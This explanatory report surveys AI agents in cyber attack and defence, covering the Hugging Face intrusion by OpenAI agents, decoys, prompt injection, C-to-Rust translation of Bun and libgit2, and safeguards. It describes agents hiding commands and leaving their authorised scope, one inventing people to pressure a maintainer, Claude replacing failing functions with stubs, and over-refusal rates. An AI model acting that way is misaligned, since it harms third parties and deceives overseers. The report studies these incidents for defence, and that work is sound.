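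To remove the intruders, Hugging Face closed the two routes they had used, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules on what software its servers may run, and called in outside investigators and the police.

Staff then had to work out what the agents had done. They recovered logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and gave more than 17,000 recorded actions to their own analysis agents. The safeguards on commercial models blocked this work, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face estimates it would normally have taken days. It advises other defenders to choose and test an open-weight model they can run themselves before they need one.

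High speed helps defenders notice an attack, but it doesn't make every part of the attack easy to see. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents took 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, a figure from the investigation described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). But the agents encrypted most of their commands and sent orders through ordinary public websites, and Hugging Face had to separate the real damage from decoy activity.

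OpenAI's experience suggests that detection alone isn't enough. Its monitoring tool raised a correct alert two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, where some hostile behaviour is normal, and decided they didn't need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

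### Decoys and false credentials

Defenders can also set traps. A decoy system, or honeypot, is a machine that looks useful to an intruder but does no real work. A false credential is a password or access key that opens nothing and raises an alarm when someone tries it. Defenders can plant misleading content, such as a fake network map, to waste an intruder's time.

Traps largely avoid the problem of false alarms, since staff have no reason to use a password that opens nothing. They are also more likely to catch intruders who try many things. If 20 of the 100 credentials on a network are fake, an intruder who tries one at random has a 20 per cent chance of raising the alarm, and one who tries ten has about a 90 per cent chance.

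The agents that attacked Hugging Face might have been easy to catch this way. On 10 July, one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, checked that the accounts could make changes on the platform, and shared the credentials with the other agents. If even one of those credentials had been a trap, that check would have raised an alarm the day before the break-in. The attacker on the simulated company network also relied on a password it had found in a log, where a defender could have planted a false one.

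Agents may be easier to fool than people for other reasons too. They may follow instructions hidden in a document, and copies of the same model are likely to fall for the same trick. They can also spend hours on a hopeless approach, as the attacker did against the healthcare provider and government agency.

But an agent can compare hundreds of details and notice that a supposedly busy server has no recent files. An attacker who loses one agent to a trap can start another at little cost. Agents can also warn each other. Those in the OpenAI test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so news of a decoy could have reached hundreds of them, though false information could have spread just as quickly.

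Few studies have measured how often decoys fool attacking agents. *Hiding in the AI Traffic* (2025) suggests, as future work, that a defending agent could create fake vulnerable systems and flood an attacker's communications with false data. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes a simulation in which a defender based on OpenAI's o3-mini strongly favoured deploying decoys and avoided restoring infected machines. It did worse than a defender trained by trial and error, which used other methods. This result reflects one old model's choice of tactics, and a better defender might use decoys alongside repairs.

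A useful experiment would give human experts and attacking agents the same decoys, and record how many in each group touched a decoy and how much time they lost. It should include agents that know decoys may be present, since real attackers would soon learn to expect them.

### When the defending agent is the target

An attacker can use the same kind of trick on a defending agent, which reads emails, file names, web requests and other text that an intruder may have written. If the intruder hides instructions in that text, the agent may treat them as orders from its owner. Researchers call this prompt injection. For example, the intruder might write in a file name that the security team has approved the activity and that the agent should ignore it.

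The consequences of deceiving an agent depend on its permissions. An agent that can only write reports might hide an intrusion. One with an administrator's password could create an account for the intruder or switch off the alarms. Mayoral-Vilches, who argues strongly for using agents in defence, accepts that each one gives attackers a new target.

Prompt injection works well against other kinds of AI system. Shahriar and colleagues cite one method that succeeded against 31 of 36 real applications built on language models, and another that succeeded 71 per cent of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks such as handling email. These systems weren't guarding networks, so the rates may not apply to a defending agent. A defending agent should at least expect hostile text, but it also has to read far more text from strangers than these systems do. If several agents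 work together, one deceived agent may mislead the others, because agents tend to trust each other's messages.

Owners can limit the damage by separating the part of the system that reads the logs from the part that acts. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) gave each defending agent limited access to the logs and a fixed list of actions it could request. An ordinary program rejected any request that wasn't in a set format or on the list. In 18 trials against a simulated attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group, the agents blocked and contained the attack 13 times. In four other trials the program rejected a badly formed request, and in the remaining one the agent decided to do nothing.

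The strict format therefore had a drawback, since a correct decision in the wrong form doesn't stop an intruder. Barbieri and colleagues' list also can't prevent every deception. If blocking a machine is on the list, an intruder can still try to persuade the agent to block the wrong one. But the agent can't create new accounts or delete backups, whatever it reads.

Defenders can also limit an agent's credentials. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends giving each account only the access it needs, using credentials that soon expire, and watching for automated accounts that behave strangely. In the Hugging Face break-in, a single shared credential carried full administrator rights over a group of servers, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. A defending agent with a permanent credential like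 that would be just as valuable to an attacker.

Agents can also test a risky change on a copy of the network before making it on the real one. Shahriar and colleagues describe a system for cloud services that works this way. Such a test could have caught the firewall rules that made every server unreachable in the experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. Testing takes time, so it suits hardening and restoration better than an emergency, when the agent may have to block an intruder first and check the side effects afterwards.

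## Removing whole classes of flaws

A patch removes one flaw and a defending agent limits the damage from those that remain, but programmers can still make the same kind of mistake again. Developers can instead rebuild software so that a whole class of mistakes can't happen, or can't do much harm. They can switch to a safer programming language, prove that the code does what it should, or give each part of a program so few permissions that an attacker gains little by taking it over. Most projects could never afford the skilled labour this takes, but agents are making some of that work much cheaper.

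### Memory errors

*Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) describes a small program in C, the language of much of the world's older software. The program sets aside eight characters of memory for a password. If someone enters a longer one, the extra characters spill into the neighbouring memory, where the program records whether the password was right. A programmer can patch this flaw by making the program check the length. But C doesn't require such checks, so the next program may have the same flaw.

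Programmers call this a buffer overflow. Another common memory error is use-after-free, where a program keeps using memory it has already released. Wallach, who manages DARPA's research on the problem, says roughly 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities in critical software such as Chrome and Windows come from memory errors.

Rust, a newer language, rules out nearly all of these flaws. Its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. A Rust program also checks lengths as it runs and stops before writing past the end of a buffer. Programmers can bypass some of these rules in blocks marked "unsafe", which they need for tasks such as calling a C library.

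Google has spent several years rewriting sensitive parts of Android in Rust. Wallach says Android now has substantially fewer memory vulnerabilities, though some remain. The expense has kept most others from rewriting their old code. He quotes an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line.

### Translating C automatically

DARPA's TRACTOR programme, which began in June 2025, pays six teams to automate the translation of C into Rust. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that one team, from four universities, received $5 million. The goal, according to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, is code as good as a skilled Rust programmer would write. An older tool, c2rust, already converts C to Rust mechanically, but its output keeps the original's risky memory handling in unsafe code, so it does little for security.

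*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's TRACTOR tool, which uses a language model only to translate C into Rust. Ordinary software splits the C program into functions and data structures and gives them to the model in order, starting with those the others depend on. The compiler rejects any translation that contains unsafe code, and the model tries again. The tool then connects the new Rust to the remaining C and runs the tests on the combined program. If a test fails, the model translates that piece again from scratch.

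On 80 small C projects from TRACTOR's evaluators, this method with Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 75 translations that passed every test, and with GPT-5.4 it produced 70. When the models had no test results to guide them, the counts fell to 73 and 63. The projects had at most 3,000 lines each, and some had only one test.

Intel also translated a much larger program, a command-line tool based on the libgit2 library, without using its tests. The result compiled and contained no unsafe code, but several commands crashed immediately. One bug was comparing the memory addresses of two items instead of their contents, which is safe in Rust but always gave the wrong answer. A developer working with an agent got the official benchmark script running after eight hours and another $6.50 in model costs.

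Wallach thinks showing that two programs are equivalent is harder than translating one into the other. Old programs often have few tests and may have no written description of what they should do. Exact equivalence also isn't always desirable, since a faithful copy of the password program would still let in someone who typed too much. Intel's tests therefore compare the two versions only where the rules of C define what should happen.

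Agents can write some of the missing tests. Intel asked Claude Mythos Preview to write tests for 68 C libraries. The tests exercised an average of 88 per cent of the branches (the points where a program can go one way or another) and cost about $13 per library. Translations guided by these tests did as well as those guided by experts' tests. But an agent that derives tests from old code can mistake a wrong output for the intended one, and its tests then preserve the error.

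### Porting Bun in 11 days

The largest public example of AI translation is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, from Zig to Rust. Zig, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, used Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Zig between 3 and 14 May 2026. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the result.

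Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 files. Two reviewing agents checked each piece of work. They saw only the new code, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Other agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests.

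Bun's tests are written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux they make nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and says he skipped or deleted none. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports critics' complaint that some tests had been changed to let the Rust version pass. Sumner's statement doesn't answer this, because someone can change a test without skipping or deleting it. Running the tests from before the port on the Rust version would be a better check.

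The port still introduced 19 known regressions, meaning it broke things that used to work. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check meant only for developers, so Rust left it out of the released version.

Another regression shows what Rust adds. The agents had copied a mistake from the Zig code that could make Bun write just past the end of a list. They had also left in a placeholder value that made real projects more likely to trigger the mistake. On Mac and Linux, the Zig version would have written to the wrong memory. The Rust version crashed instead, which is annoying for users but much less useful to an attacker than corrupted memory.

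However, the port didn't make Bun fully memory-safe. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI produced a week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. It estimated that developers could replace about 9,300 with safe code, but that about 4,000 would have to stay. It also found functions marked as safe that weren't. In July, Sumner still counted about 13,000 uses of "unsafe", covering about 4 per cent of the Rust code. That percentage probably understates the danger, since one error in an unsafe block can corrupt memory that safe code relies on. Bun also still depends on large C and C++ components, including its JavaScript engine.

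Intel and Sumner made opposite choices about what to get right first.

| | Intel's libgit2 translation | Bun |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | About 112,000 lines of C | 535,496 lines of Zig |
| Priority | No unsafe code | Same behaviour as before |
| First complete version | Compiled, but some commands crashed | Passed every test |
| Unsafe code left | None | About 4% |
| Model cost | About $2,500 | About $165,000 |
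| Model cost per original line | 2 cents | 31 cents |

Sumner's order is easier to adopt for software that people already depend on, because users get a working program straight away. But the security comes later, and only if someone pays for the clean-up.

### What the port really cost

Sumner thinks three engineers could have ported Bun by hand in about a year. If each costs $300,000, that comes to $900,000, between five and six times the model's $165,000. Comparing the port's 31 cents a line with Wallach's figure of $1,000 overstates the saving, because it makes the port look more than 3,000 times cheaper. The $165,000 also leaves out Sumner's own time, and Lockwood (2026) points out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that it doesn't seem to include the computers that ran the tests. Lockwood adds that many open-source maintainers couldn't afford even the model.

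Speed may matter more than the saving. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years because colleagues keep adding features to the old version. An 11-day port leaves little time for that to happen.

Checking took much longer than translating. The Rust version still had no stable release at the end of July, and Lockwood found that the number of open code changes from Bun's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. The first stable release came out on 20 August, according to *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), 14 weeks after the merge.

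The new version does seem to work. Willison (2026) reports in *9 posts tagged “bun”* that he found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that the new version was already running on many people's machines. Prisma, an outside company, found that the port behaved better on its hosting service than the old stable release. But Prisma warned that the unsafe code still needed auditing, and neither finding shows how many exploitable flaws remain.

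It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from Rust. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who created Zig, argues that Bun's main problem was the quality of its code. After the port, Sumner's team also ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began fuzzing every parser (code that interprets incoming data) around the clock. These measures would probably have helped the Zig version too.

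### Proofs and their specifications

Tests check some inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, far too many to try. In formal verification, someone writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what the code must do, and then a proof that the code meets it. A separate program checks every step of the proof.

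This arrangement suits AI models because nobody has to trust them. The National Academies warn that there are no clear guarantees about how AI models will behave, but a sound checker rejects a wrong proof whoever wrote it, and the model can try again.

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that combine a general-purpose model with a checker in this way. It also says that several models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and that better mathematical reasoning helps with verifying safety-critical software. Olympiad results are only indirect evidence about software, because each problem comes with an exact statement of what to prove and most programs don't. A more direct test would measure how many programs with expert-written specifications an agent can prove correct, and at what cost.

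As proofs get cheaper, the specification becomes the weak point, because a proof says nothing about requirements that nobody wrote down. Suppose a clinic wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and its specification says only that the output must be in order:

output[*i*] ≤ output[*j*] whenever *i* < *j*

A routine that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a checker will accept the proof. The specification also has to say that every value *v* appears as often in the output as in the input:

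count(*v*, output) = count(*v*, input)

For the input 3, 1, 3, only the first of these outputs is right.

| Output | In order | Contains the same values | Contains each value equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Empty list | Yes | No | No |

The same thing can happen with security. The water company in the earlier example could prove that its website shows meter readings only to customers who have logged in. One customer could still see another customer's readings, because the specification didn't limit customers to their own.

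Agents may find such gaps often, since they keep trying until something passes. When Sumner asked for each part of Bun to compile, Claude replaced some functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Arvinte and Cornelius warn that a model can write tests that always pass. Developers can test a specification on deliberately broken programs, such as the sorting routine that returns nothing, and tighten it if any of them pass. People who know what the software is for should also read the specification, which is more practical than reading the whole program.

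### Flaws in AI-written code

Agents also write a growing share of new software, and could add flaws faster than translation and proof remove them. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 30 per cent of the Python functions from American open-source contributors in 2024. They also cite one study in which AI-written code ran at least three times slower than code written by people, and another in which AI-written code was often more complex and harder to maintain. These are faults of quality rather than security, and the models are now old, but people are more likely to miss a flaw in complicated code.

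In a more recent example, from the Bun port, Claude wrote Rust code that passed memory to a C library but freed it while the library was still using it. The library would later have freed it a second time. The code compiled despite this use-after-free error, but a reviewing agent caught it before the merge.

That is some evidence for having a second agent review code without seeing the first one's reasoning. Sumner doesn't say how many errors the reviewers missed, and reviewers based on the same model as the agent that wrote the code may miss the same errors it does. A compiler that rejects unsafe code protects better against memory errors, because it applies the same rule to every line. Fuzzing then helps find the remaining flaws. Bun's fuzzers ran its parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

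### Giving each part few permissions

Some flaws will survive these measures, so developers also try to limit what an attacker can do with one. Suppose a clinic's website turns uploaded documents into images. An attacker who takes over the converter can copy every patient record if the converter has access to the patient database. Running the converter in a sandbox, with no network connection and access to only one document at a time, limits the attacker to that document and little else. Firefox's sandbox limits attackers in a similar way. Wallach notes that Chrome also has a sandbox and still has security problems.

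An agent could reduce the labour by listing which files and services each component uses, then proposing to remove every other permission. But the list could miss rare uses. A billing program that needs a certain file only at the end of the year would fail in December if the agent had watched it only in June. Somebody who knows the business should therefore check the list.

Hardware can also catch memory errors. Recent Apple devices put a four-bit tag on each piece of memory and on each pointer to it, and stop the program if the tags don't match. Four bits allow only 16 tags, so if tags were random, about one stray access in 16 would go unnoticed. Tagging protects old C programs without a rewrite, but only on new machines.

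### Why this helps defenders more than search does

Guo, Potter and colleagues worried about defensive abilities that attackers can use just as well, and searching for flaws is the clearest case. Translation and proof are less useful to attackers. An attacker can also translate a hospital's software into Rust, but can't use the result to break in. Attackers might still learn something from places where a proof fails or a translation behaves oddly. For example, Bun's audit published a list of functions wrongly marked as safe, with ways to trigger the errors, although no released version contained those functions yet.

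In the earlier illustration, the number of usable flaws was *N* × *a* × (1 − *d* × *p*). Better search and repair change *a*, *d* and *p*, while removing a class of flaws reduces *N*. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side finds half of them, and defenders close in time 60 per cent of those they find. Attackers then have 35 usable flaws. If 70 of the 100 are memory errors, and a translation removes 65 of these but adds five flaws of other kinds, *N* falls to 40 and attackers have 14 usable flaws. Faster repair alone couldn't achieve this, since attackers would still have 25 if defenders closed every flaw they found.

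Organisations that patch late could gain a lot. They still have to install the new version once, but after that they have fewer urgent patches to miss. The gain is smaller for programs in languages such as Python or Java, which already prevent most memory errors.

Wallach would start with parsers, because they handle data from untrusted sources and because handwritten parsers in C or C++ are arguably the source of 80 per cent of published flaws. But a parser in a safe language can still misread its input, and an attacker can exploit that to send commands to a database. A program in a safe language can also stop when users need it. Wallach attributes a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 to Rust code that tried to use a value that wasn't there.

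Many intrusions don't involve faulty code. A server written in Rust accepts a stolen password as readily as one written in C, and proving a program correct doesn't stop an administrator from leaving its database open to the internet. An attacker may also trick an employee into installing malicious software or approving a payment. Limiting each account's permissions helps in all these cases, because the attacker gets only what that account can reach.

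Processors save time by predicting which instructions come next. Attacks such as Meltdown and Spectre exploit flaws in how processors do this, and can reveal secrets even from programs with no errors. Wallach suggests that processors could use the list lengths that Rust tracks to block some of these predictions, but the processor instruction he describes for this is hypothetical.

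## Designing the agent so that it helps defenders more

Safer code and tighter permissions make a system harder to attack, whatever agent the attacker uses. Developers can also design the agent itself to help a hospital's security team more than a ransomware gang. To do this, they have to control which tasks the agent does, for whom and on whose machines. They also have to keep a defender's agent within its scope, because an agent that goes beyond its authorised targets is attacking systems without permission.

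### Which tasks help which side

Some security tasks help defenders far more than attackers, and a few do the opposite.

| Task | Value to a defender | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Installing patches and hardening settings | Closes known holes | Almost none |
| Writing detection rules | Catches intruders | Small, unless the rules leak and show what to avoid |
| Writing a patch | Removes the flaw | Shows where the flaw was, which helps against machines without the patch |
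| Finding flaws | Shows what to repair | Shows what to exploit |
| Analysing compiled programs | Reveals flaws in old products and shows what a suspicious file does | Reveals flaws in products whose source code is private |
| Building exploits | Proves that a flaw is real and tests the patch | Provides a way in |
| Hiding from detection and deceiving staff | Useful only for testing one's own defences | Essential to many intrusions |

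Developers can have the agent help anyone with hardening and refuse most requests to deceive staff, without hindering defenders much. Requests to find flaws or build exploits are much harder to decide about. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls many cyber abilities inherently dual-use and says companies have to take the benefits to defenders into account.

The target matters as well as the task, since outsiders can search open-source code but rarely a company's private code.

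### Why developers can't remove only the dangerous part

According to IDM's *Glasswing ANZ Shut Out, But OpenAI Opens a Door*, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose coding and reasoning skills make it good at finding flaws. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, likewise say it specialises in long coding jobs and had no specific training in cybersecurity.

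This makes sense because attacking software takes skills that a good programmer also needs. A model can only notice that a website doesn't check who is asking for a record if it understands what the code is supposed to do, and it needs the same understanding to write the missing check. A long attack also resembles a long debugging job. Help Net Security reports that the agents on AISI's Zero Energy range formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

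Developers should therefore expect a model that learns to repair difficult flaws to also learn something about how to exploit them, but they can still restrict how people use it.

### Filters, refusals and monitoring

Developers could remove malware and exploits from the training data. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that this does little to prevent attacks, because a model can work out an attack from general knowledge and an agent can look up information as it works. Filtering probably also hurts defenders, since a model that has seen no malware will be worse at recognising it.

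Developers can also train the model to refuse harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of cyber requests that the company's rules disallow, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But these are OpenAI's own figures, and they don't measure what share of attacks the refusals would prevent. Zhuo and colleagues point out that an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless.

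Refusals also need maintenance. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safety rules, and had to adjust what the models refuse (OpenAI's November 2026 safety report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

Classifiers check requests and answers separately from the model, so developers can update the classifiers without retraining the model. Monitoring accounts may also reveal attacks that show up only as a pattern across a week of requests. Developers can then treat suspicious users differently, as OpenAI does by training Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI also says later tests indicate that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face.

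None of these measures binds someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers.

### How often safeguards stop defenders

Safeguards can also stop legitimate work. The basic measure is:

false refusal rate = legitimate requests refused ÷ all legitimate requests

No one seems to have published a false refusal rate for defenders using a current model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI vice-president Amelia Glaese said the extra safeguards on Astra may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*.

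BountyBench comes closest to measuring unwarranted refusals. All its tasks were legitimate research, yet o3 refused far more often in OpenAI's own harness than in the researchers'. A single refusal rate for a model can therefore be misleading.

Even a low rate of false refusals can be a serious problem for agents, because their jobs have many steps. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false refusal, about 40 per cent of jobs will have at least one. Cutting the rate to 0.1 per cent per step would reduce that to about 5 per cent of jobs.

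Developers could measure how much safeguards hinder defenders by having the agent attempt jobs that real security teams have already completed, with and without safeguards, and counting the jobs that fail only with safeguards on. They should publish that figure next to the refusal rate for harmful requests, since a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on that rate alone.

### How long safeguards delay attackers

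AISI measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request. The time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). But every system AISI tested remained vulnerable, and the result covers safeguards in general, not only those against cyberattacks.

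Several hours of expert work is a small obstacle for a state and a larger one for a novice. The attempts may also give the developer time to notice the account and close it.

Attackers who can't get past the safeguards can wait for an open-weight model. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than in 2025. If the length of task that agents can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks about 36 to 55 per cent as long as those the best model can handle.

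Perfect safeguards on closed models would therefore give defenders a lead of a few months. Defenders benefit from open-weight models too, as Hugging Face did when it analysed its break-in.

### Permissive versions for vetted users

A developer can avoid some false refusals by offering defenders a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI announced one such version, GPT-5.4-Cyber, on 14 April 2026. According to IDM, it is a version of GPT-5.4 with further training for defensive work, and it refuses fewer security requests and can analyse compiled software without the source code. Such analysis helps an organisation that depends on an old product whose maker has closed or won't share the code.

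In August OpenAI added GPT-5.6-Cyber and split its programme for defenders into two levels. According to Axios, Daybreak Blue provides GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards, while Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber for confirming exploits and for more advanced research. The public version of Astra is more limited. *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*, in The Indian Express, reports that the model will review code for security but refuses to write a demonstration exploit.

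When a developer gives vetted users a more permissive version of the agent, it relies on the vetting instead of guessing each user's intentions from the wording of their requests. If a criminal steals a vetted user's account, or an employee misuses one, the agent will help the attacker as much as it would have helped the defender. Monitoring therefore matters more for these accounts than for ordinary ones, even though their owners have passed more checks.

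### Tying the agent to its owner's systems

Developers can also require users to show that they control the target. In the water company example, the service could give the security officer a code to put on the company's website, and start work only once the code appears there. The thief can't change the website, so they would fail the check. For open-source software, a developer can scan at the maintainers' request, as Anthropic's OSS Scanner does.

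Happe and colleagues argue for building authorisation into an agent's design instead of relying on its operator's good intentions. For example, the agent could be blocked from copying data out of a network until a human overseer approves. They caution that human approval prevents accidents but doesn't stop criminals, who will approve their own attacks. Requiring operators to prove that they control the target system is better protection against criminals, since most of them can't do this for somebody else's system.

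Requiring users to prove they control what they test would stop independent researchers from testing a company's product, even though outsiders do find real flaws, as they did in Firefox. The check would also wrongly approve an intruder who already has an administrator's password, or someone who uploads a copy of an open-source program as their own.

A related option is for the service to build the exploit in a sealed environment, use it to test a patch, and give the user only the patch and the test results. This preserves much of the exploit's value to defenders. P2Patch, for example, used new exploits to improve its patches, and nobody outside the system needed to see the exploits.

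But a maintainer who receives only a patch has to trust the service's claim that the flaw is real, and can't turn the exploit into a permanent test as curl's maintainers do. The patch also shows an attacker where to look. The two restrictions therefore work best together, because an owner who has proved control can install the patch before anyone else sees it.

### The case for teaching agents to hack

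Zhuo and colleagues think that restricting models is not enough, and that defenders should deliberately train agents to attack. They start from the economics of crime. An attack on many victims is worthwhile if:

chance of success × gain from a success > cost of an attempt

If an attempt costs $2 and a success brings in $1,000, the attacker profits as long as more than one attempt in 500 works. Agents can therefore be dangerous well before they are expert hackers.

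Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders need to predict what criminals' agents will do, because safeguards can't stop criminals who run their own models. Running an attacking agent on a copy of the defender's own systems could show which flaws an attacker would choose and how they would combine them, which a list of flaws doesn't show. Companies already hire people for this kind of penetration testing, but people can't test thousands of systems continually.

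They propose three steps. Researchers should first build tests that cover every stage of an attack, including those that existing tests leave out, such as combining several exploits. They should then train agents on cyber ranges instead of relying on workflows that experts design by hand. An exploit on a range either works or fails, so the agent gets a clear signal to learn from.

The third step is containment, and the rest of the proposal depends on it. Developers would test each version of an attacking agent and decide where it may run based on its abilities. The agent would work only in isolated, audited copies of real systems, with a record of everything it does. Developers would turn its findings into patches and tests, and use them to train separate defensive agents, which they could release.

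When Zhuo and colleagues made the proposal in February 2026, they described agents trained to find zero-days as underexplored. Two months later, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days. This supports Zhuo and colleagues' prediction that such agents were coming, but it weakens the case for special training, because a general-purpose model found them without it. The benefit of their plan now depends on how much a specialist agent could add to what general-purpose models can do, which they don't estimate.

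They answer several objections, including that criminals will avoid agents because agents are unreliable. They reply that criminals adopted earlier tools, such as phishing kits, while those were still unreliable. There is now some direct evidence of criminals using agents. Happe and colleagues cite JadePuffer, in July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely. But the AI companies' abuse reports they reviewed suggest that attackers mostly use models to speed up familiar work.

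A harder objection is that the trained abilities could leak. Zhuo and colleagues argue that access controls fail in the long run because people can steal, copy or independently recreate a restricted model. Their argument applies equally to an attacking agent on a secure range. It also casts doubt on the defensive agents they want to release, because an agent that has learned from records of attacks and can trace a flaw to its cause may need little further training to exploit one.

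Patches and tests are safer to release than agents. A published patch may reveal one flaw, but it can't be used to find others. Zhuo and colleagues' plan is therefore most convincing when the attacking agent stays contained and only its results are released.

### When an agent leaves its scope

Events in summer 2026 showed that even specialists find containment difficult. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July evaluation of seven models, which were run a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full abilities.

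In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These aren't reliable failure rates, because most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent, and later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one left behind.

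In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, then invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

The agents misbehaved partly because of their instructions. According to OpenAI, these named the networks that were in scope and several systems that weren't. AISI meant everything outside the simulated networks to be off limits, but hadn't told the agents not to act against others on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't finish the task within its scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

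Willison found the behaviour unsurprising, given the open internet access and the missing classifiers. Those choices explain why nothing stopped the agents, but not why some models left their scope much more often than others. The result is still relevant to defenders, who may want to give an agent internet access and remove its cyber safeguards for the same practical reasons.

### Measuring whether agents stay in scope

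AISI then tested this behaviour more systematically in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target depends on, such as an open-source library. AISI put OpenAI's models in simulated hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be available. Other AI models simulated the results of every action, so the agents couldn't reach any real system.

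The researchers wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one five times with GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers off. They set aside the ten in which Astra had most often gone out of scope in early testing, and used the other 90 to measure its behaviour more broadly.

GPT-6 Astra carried out a full attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The GPT-5.5 result comes from fewer scenarios. All the rates might have been higher with longer runs, because some agents ran out of time mid-attack.

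The tests are deliberately hard, so these rates don't apply to everyday work. In OpenAI's own, much broader simulations, Astra did better than its predecessor. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that there were 34 serious warnings about Astra's behaviour across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could well be safer on typical tasks and more dangerous when it is stuck on a hard one. Both matter to defenders, because the jobs they most want help with are often hard.

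Clearer instructions greatly reduced full attacks. On the ten scenarios they had set aside, Souly and colleagues added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52 per cent) to 4 of 49 (8 per cent). An organisation still couldn't accept an agent that attacks a stranger in 8 per cent of hard jobs.

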